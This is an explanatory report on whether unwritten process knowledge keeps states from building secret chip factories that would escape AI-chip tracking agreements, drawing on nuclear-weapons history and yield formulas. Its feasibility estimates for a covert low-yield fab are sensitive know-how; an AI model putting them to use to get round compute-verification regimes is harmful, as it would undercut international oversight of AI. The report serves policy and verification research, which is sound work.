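# Tacit process knowledge as a barrier to secret chip factories, and whether AI assistance erodes it

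## What is a secret chip factory, and why does unwritten knowledge matter to it?

A fab, short for fabrication plant, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A clandestine fab, or secret fab, is one whose owner hides its existence or output from authorities or treaty partners entitled to know about it. Secret fabs come up mainly in writing about AI policy. Advanced AI runs on specialised chips that very few factories make, so several groups of researchers have proposed that governments enforce rules on AI by tracking the chips. A secret fab would undercut those rules by producing untracked chips.

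A secret chip factory would be hard to build, partly because chipmaking is difficult to learn from documents. A company can buy the right machines, install them correctly and still produce almost no working chips, because much of what makes a process work is the skill and judgement of people who have run it for years. It is unclear how much this protects against secret factories, and whether capable AI assistants weaken that protection.

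### From blank wafer to working chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers. The transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, are at the bottom, in the silicon itself. Layers of metal wiring, separated by insulation, sit above them. The fab builds the stack from the bottom up, repeating much the same cycle for each layer.

The cycle starts with deposition, in which a machine lays a thin film of material across the whole wafer. Next, in patterning, a machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, and a lithography machine shines light onto it through a mask, a plate that carries that layer's design. A chemical developer washes away part of the resist, and the rest serves as a stencil. In etching, a reactive gas or liquid removes the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. The layers that form transistors also need doping, in which a machine fires charged atoms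 of an element such as boron or phosphorus into chosen regions of the silicon to change how it conducts. Heating then repairs the damage to the crystal. Cleaning removes leftover resist, chemical residue and stray particles, since a speck far too small to see can ruin a chip. Between these steps, other machines polish the surface flat and measure the result.

A simple older process takes several hundred such operations and an advanced one takes more than a thousand, so a wafer spends weeks or months in the fab. At the end, a test machine touches fine needles to each die (a single chip, before or after it is cut from the wafer) and records which ones work. A saw then cuts up the wafer, and the working dies go into protective packages and are tested again.

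A recipe is the settings for one machine at one step, such as gas flows, temperature, pressure and time. The process flow is the full ordered list of steps that turns a blank wafer into finished chips. Process integration is the work of making the steps function together, and it is a speciality of its own because each step changes the conditions for those that follow. For instance, a heating step late in the flow also spreads the atoms that the doping machine put in near the start. If a film comes out slightly too thick, the next etch may not get all the way through it. An engineer who improves one recipe can therefore end up with fewer working chips, and may not find out until the wafer is tested weeks later.

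The die yield, or simply the yield, is the share of chips on finished wafers that work. Losses compound over a long flow. If each of five hundred steps spared 99 per cent of the chips, fewer than one in a hundred would work at the end. A fab's working yield is the yield it needs to meet its owner's purpose. A government that wants a limited number of chips and does not mind the price may need a far lower yield than a commercial fab does.

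A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named after a length such as 180 nm or 2 nm (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Smaller nodes are newer and harder to manufacture. The lengths once matched a real dimension of the transistor but are now just labels. Almost every claim about how hard chipmaking is depends on the node, since a claim that is true of a 2 nm process may be false of a 180 nm one, which the industry already had in production at the end of the 1990s.

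### What a recipe leaves out

Explicit knowledge is set out in words, numbers or drawings, so someone can copy it without the author's help. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who made the idea well known, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell".

Suppose a fab has a working etch recipe, a single page that lists the gases, the amount of each, the pressure, the electrical power and the time in seconds. That page is explicit knowledge, and anyone who photographs it has all of it. The fab buys a second machine of the same model and loads the same recipe, but the wafers come out wrong, perhaps with the pattern cut too deep at the edge and too shallow in the middle. Nothing on the page explains why. The new machine might lack the film of residue that built up on the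 old machine's chamber walls over months of use and changes the chemistry of the gas. A flow controller might read slightly high, or a part might be worn on the old machine and still new on this one. An engineer who has seen the fault before has a fair idea where to start from the shape of the error across the wafer, but one without that experience may spend weeks changing the wrong settings.

Some of what the experienced engineer knows can be written down. In a well-run fab, once someone has traced the fault to residue, the remedy becomes a written procedure. The sense of which cause to suspect first is much harder to write down. Part of the missing knowledge isn't in anyone's head, because nobody knows how the new machine differs from the old one until someone runs wafers on it and measures them. Even a fab that hired the best etch engineer in the world would have to go through learning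 cycles, which are rounds of changing the process, running wafers, measuring them and deciding what to change next. The same is true with any adviser, human or artificial, who can pass on what others have learned but cannot know the quirks of a machine that nobody has measured.

### Why secret fabs come up in AI policy

Training an advanced AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give the usual reason for focusing on computing power, which is that chips are physical objects and so easier to control than data or algorithms. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a typical scheme in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track chip production closely so that new chips go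 only to those centres.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues against relying on searches for hidden data centres instead of tracking chips. A developer could spread a large training run over many sites, and a site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws only about 6 megawatts, similar to some 5,500 American homes. Roughly 500 data centres around the world already have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of that size if it already had the chips. They would rather follow the chips from the factory onwards, since fewer than 20 facilities make the relevant ones. Such tracking would miss chips made in a secret factory, and many verification approaches, they write, "require that secret AI chip production be infeasible".

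Other proposals build the rule into the chip. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed hardware that runs a program only if the program comes with a formal mathematical proof that it meets stated safety requirements. The developer finds the proof, perhaps with an AI system's help, and the hardware checks it, which is much easier. People then have to trust the checker and the wording of the requirements, but not the developer or the AI that wrote the code. But ordinary chips run any program without checking for a proof, so the scheme constrains only people who cannot get ordinary chips.

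Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out the same dependence in a related design, tamper-proof chips that will not run work that breaches an agreement. Such chips would make a hidden data centre useless for violations. But this holds only once someone has found the fabs, and perhaps the older clusters of chips too, probably with satellite images and other less technical methods.

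### What verification researchers have concluded about undeclared fabs

Researchers who work on verifying AI agreements mostly think a secret fab for advanced chips is unlikely to succeed, at least for now. But they discuss it only briefly, and their reasons differ.

Scher and Thiergart judge that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult". This judgement is a one-line note in a table of intelligence methods, with no argument given there, and they describe most of their feasibility estimates as quick and low in confidence. The reasons found elsewhere in the paper are mostly about equipment. Advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Scher and Thiergart think that tracking such critical components would likely make it feasible to prevent covert production for years. They are less sure about tracking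 raw materials, which may not be specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking.

They address knowledge when they suggest that governments keep track of experts. They estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and they argue that a country would find it very difficult to build state-of-the-art chip production without them. This argument covers only the state of the art, so it gives little guidance about a fab whose owner would settle for a process from twenty years ago.

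Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, discusses how to detect a secret fab. Intelligence agencies would look for signs of construction, monitors would check suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases, and inspectors could demand access to suspect places. None of these methods depends on whether the fab would ever produce a working chip. Baker has reason to take undeclared sites seriously. An early system for verifying nuclear treaties concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every weapons programme involved was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon. The chip supply chain is far more concentrated than the supply of uranium, which should make detection easier. But enrichment plants release particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Wasil,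 Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also include remote sensing of chip plants and inspections of fabs among their ten methods. They list local chip manufacturing as a way for a country to escape monitoring of customs data, but don't consider how hard the manufacturing would be.

The commentary on a draft treaty article in *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* gives a more confident assessment, describing the supply chain as "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate". The reasons it gives all concern concentration. Taiwan's TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, probably only two or three plants support the five-nanometre node behind most AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory those chips need. Similar notes in *An International Agreement to Prevent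 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) add the caveat that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips. They also recommend tighter limits on chipmaking machines than on chips, because manufacturing capacity can keep producing chips for many years.

Market concentration is good evidence that advanced chipmaking is hard, but weaker evidence about which part is hard. A market can end up with one supplier because machines are scarce, know-how is guarded or competing is expensive.

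Barnett comes closer to an argument about learning, asking whether someone might develop a new way of making AI chips that does not need today's massive fabs. Barnett thinks this unlikely in the near term, because chipmaking is among the most complex industrial processes ever developed and new semiconductor manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. But a secret fab that copied an established process, rather than developing a new one, would start much further along.

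Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because the complexity and size required make construction infeasible. They expect this to hold for the coming years. However, the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls as algorithms improve, and estimates collected by Barnett range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If governments have to worry about ever smaller amounts of computing power, a smaller and simpler fab will be enough to break the rules, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that building one covertly becomes feasible. They expect hidden data centres to be the more pressing problem by then, because those are smaller than fabs and harder to find. They do not separate the complexity of the machines from the difficulty of learning to use them, which is the most important distinction for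 an older node.

### Equipment, materials and knowledge

A fab needs lithography machines and tools for deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA as leading suppliers of the non-lithography tools. A fab also needs wafers, for which Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO are major suppliers; photoresists, in which Japanese firms are important; and very pure gases from companies such as Linde and Air Liquide. Governments can restrict and monitor trade in these machines and materials, which is probably why verification researchers write about them so much.

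A fab also needs people who know how to make working chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) states that cutting-edge production requires both plants that cost tens of billions of dollars and specialised, hard-to-replicate know-how to reach economically viable yields. A secret fab may not need economically viable yields, so this point does not apply to it without some adjustment.

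In practice the barriers overlap. Equipment makers normally send engineers to install a machine, tune it and keep it running, so a buyer cut off from the supplier loses knowledge as well as spare parts. Considering the barriers separately is still useful because measures that protect one do little for another. Border checks that stop a lithography machine, for example, don't prevent an engineer from recalling what they learned in a former job or an AI model from answering questions about plasma chemistry.

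This report is about the knowledge barrier. If a builder already has the machines and a supply of materials, would lack of experience still keep the fab from reaching a working yield, and if so, for how long?

One view is that a lack of tacit knowledge would hold back a secret chip factory, perhaps indefinitely. Process knowledge comes from running wafers and is spread across whole teams, and a secret project cannot recruit openly or ask suppliers for help. Sociologists have made a related argument about nuclear weapons. The other view is that inexperience makes the project slower and more expensive but doesn't determine whether it succeeds. Newcomers have learned to make chips before, textbooks and patents cover a great deal about older processes, and an owner with modest aims can accept poor yields. AI systems that have absorbed this literature might shorten the learning further. Both sides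 can accept that tacit knowledge is real, but they disagree about how much of it a newcomer needs at a given node and how fast the newcomer can get it.

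## What did the study of nuclear weapons show about unwritten knowledge?

The idea that tacit knowledge can stop a country from building something draws heavily on research into nuclear weapons. Governments have guarded the knowledge of how to make them since the 1940s, and several states have tried to build them from other people's documents, which gave sociologists and historians cases to study. This research grew out of earlier work on ordinary laboratories.

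### From Polanyi to a laser that would not work

Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, used the idea of tacit knowledge to defend the freedom of science. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, traces this use to Polanyi's fear that governments, above all those of Hitler and Stalin, were destroying that freedom. State planning of research was gaining support even in Britain, where Polanyi had settled. He argued that research depends on knowledge too personal for any state to possess, so scientists should run their own affairs.

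The sociologist Harry Collins studied this kind of knowledge in *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed seven British groups trying to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first run the laser in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The device was neither large nor expensive. Its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. A considerable literature soon described the laser, and several groups tried to build one from written sources alone, but Collins found nobody who had succeeded that way. One group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up. The groups that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

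Part of the problem was that scientists held information back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always includes enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. British university groups saw each other as rivals and tended to answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing.

Complete openness would not have solved the problem, though, because the builders did not know which details mattered. Collins told Physics Today that the wire between the capacitor, a heavy electrical component, and the laser's top electrode had to be short. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to work, while people who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Written specifications could also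 mislead by being stricter than necessary. One laboratory lost perhaps six months and £2,000 because it could not machine its electrodes to the prescribed curve. Another had filed the shape by hand, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins also reports some contrary evidence. A British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser, so a strong group could apparently build one largely on its own. A journal had also just printed unusually full instructions, down to manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university was trying to follow them. Collins did not yet know whether it had succeeded, but the university had started by telephoning the authors.

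### Three reasons why knowledge goes unwritten

A later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), sorted what scientists pick up on laboratory visits into five categories. Three of them are enough to work out what a newcomer could obtain and how.

Secret knowledge is knowledge that its owners could share but choose not to. Unrecorded knowledge could easily be put into words, but people haven't written it down, either because they didn't bother or because they didn't realise it mattered. The length of the laser's wire was an example. Other knowledge can't be described well enough for a stranger to act on it.

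The sapphire study has examples of all three. For about twenty years, physicists in Moscow reported that their sapphire crystals, once struck, vibrated far longer than any Western group could manage. Nobody outside Moscow matched the result until the summer of 1999, during a Moscow physicist's second week-long visit to a laboratory in Glasgow. The crystal hung from a fine silk thread that needed a trace of grease, and nobody could state the right amount. The visitor sometimes got it by running the thread behind an ear. The Glasgow physicists learned to judge the amount from the faint band of grease left on the crystal, a skill that is hard to put into words. The visitor also used a much shorter thread than they did, for reasons that were easy to explain, but the Glasgow group had not known to ask. Western scientists also could not be sure whether the Moscow group had special crystals made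 for military purposes, and the Moscow group did nothing to clear this up.

The Glasgow group said they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a poor reading after a morning's work, while their visitor would keep making tiny adjustments for days. Collins suggests that papers could convey some of this by stating how many attempts a result took, so knowledge that seems impossible to put into words can turn out to be merely unrecorded.

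A newcomer can get secret information from a spy or a defector. Knowledge that nobody has yet written down can be passed on in a good manual or in conversation with someone who has done the work. Skill that is hard to put into words takes practice, preferably next to someone who already has it. A newcomer with enough time can instead acquire any of these by trial and error, and much of the argument about weapons is about how much time that takes.

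### How MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that weapons could be uninvented

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, although most people who write about them assume that too much is in print for that to happen. Unlike written knowledge, which lasts as long as the copies do, a skill can disappear when the people who have it stop practising and train no successors. If weapons depend on such skill, then after a long break, perhaps two generations, engineers would have to reinvent them rather than simply copy the old designs. To argue that weapons do depend on such skill, the article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on the first bomb project, designers' own accounts and the spread of weapons to other countries.

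By early 1943 the physicists on the first bomb project, at the American laboratory of Los Alamos, had the basic idea and most of the physics, and some thought the rest would be trivial. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a friend not to join because there would be little to do. The first plans provided for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimental ones, their assistants and five secretaries. Within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000, and many of their hardest problems had been in practical engineering.

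This is good evidence that physics on paper was not enough, but weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because nobody in the world yet knew much of what the laboratory needed to know in 1943. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, might have filled the gap, although they doubt it.

The study's accounts of design work came from interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories, covering only unclassified matters. Designers said that their large computer models only approximated what happened in a test. Knowing when to trust the models took judgement, which younger designers acquired by working under older ones. A newcomer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good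 designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook and failed, explaining that "it's too dynamic". Manufacturing needed judgement too. For each weapon system, designers at one laboratory received 150 to 200 requests a month to decide whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered.

The failed textbook is the article's best example of knowledge that is hard to write down, since its author was free to include secrets and was trying to record everything. But the interviewees had a reason to stress judgement. The United States was considering a permanent ban on nuclear tests, which many of them opposed, and the claim that written knowledge could not replace experience supported their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection and answer that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The other limitation seems more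 serious for a modest fab. Nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated designs with little margin for error, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that judgement may matter less in simple ones.

### Did later programmes copy or reinvent?

If documents were enough, later countries should have found building nuclear weapons much easier than the first country did. MacKenzie and Spinardi give approximate dates for the programmes, of which these five are the best documented.

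| Country | Work began | First test | Years taken | Close contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No known attempt |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No known attempt |

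The Soviet bomb project came close to a controlled test of how much stolen documents help, and most of the work remained even with them. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and Soviet spy, handed over a detailed description of the American bomb, and the Soviet team decided to copy it. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people to staff the design laboratory, and officials wondered why he needed so many. The laboratory eventually needed many times that number. The description gave the scientists the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once, but Khariton later said that they "had to do all the same calculations and experiments".

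Britain had documents and also more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. When the United States ended the collaboration, these scientists wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. They could list the components and explain the principle, but even as a group they had not taken part in all of the work, and they often knew what a component should be like without knowing how to make it. The first plan for a British atomic research establishment called for fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952, more than 1,000 people were working on the weapon alone, and its final design was not a copy of the American one.

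These histories support the claim that later programmes partly reinvented what they set out to copy. The dates are much weaker evidence of how long a lack of tacit knowledge delayed them. Britain had the most contact with experienced designers and still took longer than the Soviet Union, which MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute partly to scarcer resources and obstruction by other parts of the British state. Every country in the table also had to produce its own nuclear material, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. For that reason, MacKenzie and Spinardi do not estimate the delay in months or years.

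Some of the historical evidence fits the thesis poorly. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every country other than the United States succeeded in its first test, and the well-known failures were American. Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory founded in 1952, had access to all the written results from Los Alamos, but its first two tests failed badly. Secrecy can't explain those failures, though strained relations between the laboratories did limit personal contact. Livermore had also chosen to attempt something new, so the failures may reflect the difficulty of that attempt as much as the laboratory's inexperience.

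MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their conclusion. Reinventing nuclear weapons would be easier than inventing them was, because people would know that they were possible and related civilian and military industries would still employ people with some of the skills. All the known programmes might also have been more elaborate than necessary, in which case a cruder approach could need less skill. They conclude that the need for tacit knowledge slows a programme down and perhaps gives others time to notice it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with the unravelling of its materials, institutions and political support.

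### Evidence that newcomers can manage

In the 1960s Livermore ran a secret exercise called the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without experience could design a nuclear weapon. It recruited three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, choosing them for their ignorance of the subject, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They produced a credible design using only unclassified material. Others have partly matched this result with less support. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention reports of roughly feasible designs by undergraduates at Princeton and MIT, and by scientists waiting for security clearance.

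The experiment shows that secrecy was a weak barrier to design, because able people could work out much of what the government was hiding. It provides little evidence about the other two kinds of unwritten knowledge, because the physicists did not have to make anything. The Soviet and British teams had found that most of their trouble began after they had a design. The equivalent achievement for chips would be a group of graduates writing a plausible process flow from textbooks, without yet having processed a wafer.

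*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) is a stronger challenge to the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier, because it concerns machines that countries actually built. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, studied the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium, and argued that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s type without foreign help. The evidence is the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. MIT News reports that Kemp also found that existing policies against the spread of the technology would not have stopped past cases. Kemp concludes that governments should address why states want weapons and rely less on denying them the means.

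Kemp and the two sociologists can both be right, because they mostly write about different things. Kemp covers the production of nuclear material, and the sociologists cover the design and manufacture of the weapon. But Kemp's argument shows why the age of a technology matters. A country that wanted only the basic centrifuge could aim for a standard that others had reached decades earlier, and it would have better tools and more published science than the pioneers had. The owner of a secret fab who settled for an old node would be in a similar position. However, a centrifuge programme repeats one machine many times, while a fab has to make many different machines work in sequence.

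Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. Dennis calls this lack a "show slower". The judgement relies heavily on the histories that MacKenzie and Spinardi assembled, so it should not count as separate confirmation of them.

Dennis adds, however, that equipment can gradually replace skill. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. Chip equipment has also replaced a great deal of skill.

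Iraq's experience suggests limits to what a buyer can gain from equipment alone. Its nuclear programme began in the mid-1970s and had money, a thorough collection of published literature and much specialised equipment from Western companies, but it had not produced a weapon when war interrupted it in 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi cite an assessment that its main weakness was a lack of skilled staff. They read the case as evidence that purchased machines do not remove the need for tacit knowledge. Inexperience was not the only cause of the delay, because an Israeli air raid destroyed the programme's reactor in 1981 and forced it onto a harder route. Of the nuclear cases, Iraq's is still the closest to that of a fab builder who has bought the machines but has nobody who has run them.

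### How far does the comparison with chips hold?

A weapons designer gets very few tests, and each destroys the device and most of the instruments near it. Judgement is valuable to the designer because there is so little data to replace it. A fab can test every die on every wafer and measure wafers between steps. A bad guess sets a fab back less, so a newcomer can learn by experiment much of what an experienced engineer would have known. This difference in testing is probably the largest difference between the two fields, and it makes inexperience a weaker barrier to making chips than to making weapons.

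One designer complained to MacKenzie and Spinardi that a nuclear test gives only an integrated result, "the sum of what happened over a period of time", which several different explanations might fit. The final test of a die has the same limitation. It shows that the chip doesn't work, but often not which of several hundred steps caused the failure. Measurements during production narrow down the possible causes, but someone has to decide what to measure.

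Success in a fab is also a matter of degree. Nuclear tests have seldom left much doubt about whether they succeeded, and a government that wanted a usable weapon could do little with one that almost worked. A fab's partial success is more useful, which again favours the newcomer. If one die in ten works, the fab has produced some chips, and its engineers can see whether the next change raises the figure. This advantage is smallest at the start, when every die may fail and the final test can't distinguish a process that is nearly right from one that is hopeless. Fabs partly get around this by putting simple test patterns on their wafers, which can work and provide information long before a full chip does.

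The supply of experienced people differs even more between the two fields. The United States had only a few dozen good weapons designers, all with security clearances and working inside a closed system. Chipmaking is a large legal industry whose engineers change employers, retire, consult and teach. Someone building a secret factory could hope to hire people who have the knowledge instead of recreating it, particularly for older nodes, which many more people have worked on. That weakens the barrier considerably, although a secret project would have to approach candidates without saying much about the job. Hiring also brings in all three kinds of unwritten knowledge at once, which no document can do.

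The British experience suggests that a secret fab might need many recruits. More than twenty scientists from Los Alamos, some of them central to its work, still left gaps that took years to fill. A process engineer in a modern fab may know one group of steps extremely well and the others only in general terms. A team's usefulness would therefore depend on how much of the process flow its members cover between them, and ten excellent etching specialists would not be enough.

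That problem is worse in chipmaking because the process has many steps that interact. A weapon has thousands of parts, but engineers can make and inspect many of them separately. The steps in a process flow all act on the same wafer, so recipes that recruits brought from different companies' flows and machines might not work together. Some of the missing knowledge, such as the quirks of the fab's own machines, would belong to none of the three kinds, because nobody has it yet. The comparison with weapons probably understates this difficulty, since a newcomer that obtained every secret and hired people with every skill would still have to redo the process integration.

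## How high a yield would a small fab need?

How much a newcomer must learn depends on how many of its chips must work, which depends heavily on chip size. A process can be dirty enough to ruin nearly every large AI processor on a wafer and still produce thousands of small controller chips. Chipmakers have long used a few short formulas to estimate this difference. The formulas work well for random dirt but much less well when the process itself is wrong, which is a more likely problem for beginners.

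### The chance that a die escapes every defect

A defect is a flaw that stops a circuit from working, such as a particle that joins two wires or a pinhole in a layer of insulation. Not every particle is a defect, since a conducting speck between two wires may do no harm if the wires connect elsewhere anyway (Boning, 2008, *Control of Manufacturing Processes*, an MIT lecture course). The usual measure of a fab's cleanliness is its defect density, D0, the average number of these defects per square centimetre of wafer.

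Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, shows how yield follows from defect density. Suppose n defects land on a wafer of area W, at random and independently of each other. A die of area A covers a fraction A/W of the wafer, so any one defect misses it with probability 1 − A/W. The die works only if all n defects miss it, which has probability (1 − A/W)^n. Since n equals D0 × W, and a wafer is much larger than a die, the result is very close to

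Y = exp(−A·D0)

In this formula, called the Poisson model, Y is the yield, A·D0 is the average number of defects per die, and exp(−x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x. About 37 per cent of dies have no defects if the average is 1, but only about one in 3,000 if it is 8.

Defects from different steps add up, so engineers can calculate how much cleaning up one step would raise the yield. Removing 0.2 defects per cm² raises the yield of a 0.5 cm² die by about a tenth, but it multiplies the yield of an 8 cm² die by five.

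Systematic loss has a repeatable cause, such as a film that always comes out too thin near the wafer's edge. If Ys is the share of dies that escape such problems, the formula becomes

Y = Ys·exp(−A·D0)

A fab can estimate both D0 and Ys from a single product. Its engineers treat each pair of neighbouring dies as one die of twice the area, which works only if both dies work, and then do the same with groups of three, four and more. They then plot the logarithm of yield against area, and the points should fall near a straight line. The slope gives D0, and the line's value at zero area gives Ys.

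Real defects also tend to cluster, which raises yield because several may land on the same die. UMBC's *Design Verification & Testing*, another university course, gives the example of a wafer of 22 chips, of which 12 work when the defects are spread out and 17 work when they are clustered. The effect is far greater for large dies. Suppose a wafer averages one defect per cm², but half of it has two per cm² and the other half has none. The Poisson model, given only the average, predicts that 0.03 per cent of 8 cm² dies will work. Nearly half would work, because every die in the defect-free half is good.

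The negative binomial model allows for this by letting the defect density vary from place to place. It averages the Poisson yield over a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities that can't be negative, and the result is

Y = (1 + A·D0/α)^(−α)

In the negative binomial yield model, the cluster parameter, α, is small when defects cluster strongly. As α grows, the model approaches the Poisson model. The American chip industry's 1997 roadmap adopted the negative binomial model, according to Semiconductor Digest.

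Leachman reports that the Poisson model is accurate for dies up to about 0.25 cm², or when the average die has less than one defect. It underestimates the yield of larger dies. The negative binomial model is potentially the most accurate for those, but a fab has to estimate α from its own data. *Integrated Circuit Cost*, an exercise in computer design, uses a formula equivalent to α = 2, and the calculations below assume the same value. This may overstate the yield of large dies. *Negative binomial yield model parameter extraction using wafer probe bin map data* (1998) reports that many of the wafers it covers had higher values of α, meaning weaker clustering, than the literature typically gave.

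### The same process with small and large chips

The table gives the expected yield for three die sizes, assuming no systematic loss. In each cell, the first figure comes from the Poisson model and the second from the negative binomial model with α = 2.

| Die area | Typical product | D0 = 0.1 per cm² | D0 = 1 per cm² | D0 = 5 per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 cm² | Small controller | 99.5% / 99.5% | 95% / 95% | 78% / 79% |
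| 0.5 cm² | Medium-sized processor | 95% / 95% | 61% / 64% | 8% / 20% |
| 8 cm² | Large AI processor | 45% / 51% | 0.03% / 4% | practically 0 / 0.2% |

The smallest and largest sizes correspond to real products. The British computer company Raspberry Pi lists its RP2350 controller chip at 5.3 mm², or about 0.05 cm², and the chip's predecessor at 2.7 mm². Nvidia's H100 measures 814 mm², or just over 8 cm². TSMC makes the RP2350 on a much newer process than 180 nm, so a 180 nm fab would need a larger die for the same circuit or would have to make a simpler circuit.

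A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 13,000 of the smallest dies, after allowing for saw cuts and wasted space at the edge. Even at five defects per cm², about 10,000 of them would work. The same wafer holds only 72 dies the size of an H100, according to *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), an article by Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized AI chips. Even at one defect per cm², the Poisson model predicts only one good large chip from every 41 wafers. If the defects cluster, the prediction rises to about three good chips per wafer.

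Solving the formula for defect density shows how clean a fab must be. Under the Poisson model, one die in ten works at about 46 defects per cm² for the small controller, but at only 0.29 for the large processor. A claim about whether a newcomer could reach a working yield therefore means little unless it specifies the chip.

The yield needed also depends on how much waste the owner will pay for. The cost of a good die is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of good dies on it. Suppose, for illustration, that processing a wafer costs $10,000. At five defects per cm², each working controller costs about $1 before packaging. Raspberry Pi sells the finished RP2350 for $0.80 in bulk, so a commercial fab would lose money, but the difference would matter little to a government. At one defect per cm², each good large die costs about $3,500 if defects cluster and more than $400,000 if they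 don't. The research group Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300, which contains two large dies and expensive memory, at roughly $40,000. A determined government might well accept a cost of $3,500 per die.

The 4 per cent yield in the table depends too heavily on α to be read as a forecast. It would be 11 per cent with α = 1 and below 1 per cent with α = 5.

For a small fab, the number of wafers it can process may matter more than the cost of each. A fab that processes 1,000 wafers a month might need to make 5,000 large chips, the size of the hidden cluster that Scher and Thiergart considered. At 0.1 defects per cm², it would need about 150 wafers and finish within a week. At one defect per cm², it would need about 1,700 wafers, or less than two months' production, if clustering is as strong as α = 2, but some 200,000 wafers and 17 years under the Poisson model. These times leave out the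 weeks or months that each wafer spends in the fab. They also assume that 5,000 dies are enough, but a large die made at an old node has far fewer transistors than an H100, so the owner would need many more of them to do the same work.

An owner can also waste fewer chips by accepting inferior ones. Boning describes a batch of 100 chips from which the maker shipped only 30, sorted into three grades by speed. Some of the rejected chips worked but ran slower than the lowest grade, 300 megahertz. A commercial seller might have no customers for those chips, but a fab that uses its own chips could keep them.

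Huawei's experience suggests that even a large company will put up with low yields when it can't easily buy better chips abroad. In November 2024, Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) relayed a Reuters report that only about 20 per cent of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, although mass production was due to start within months. By February 2025 the reported yield had risen to nearly 40 per cent. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* described the production line as profitable for the first time, with a target yield of 60 per cent. Both figures come from unnamed sources and refer to production by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found dies made by TSMC in the 910C, so the reports are poor evidence of how many chips SMIC produced.

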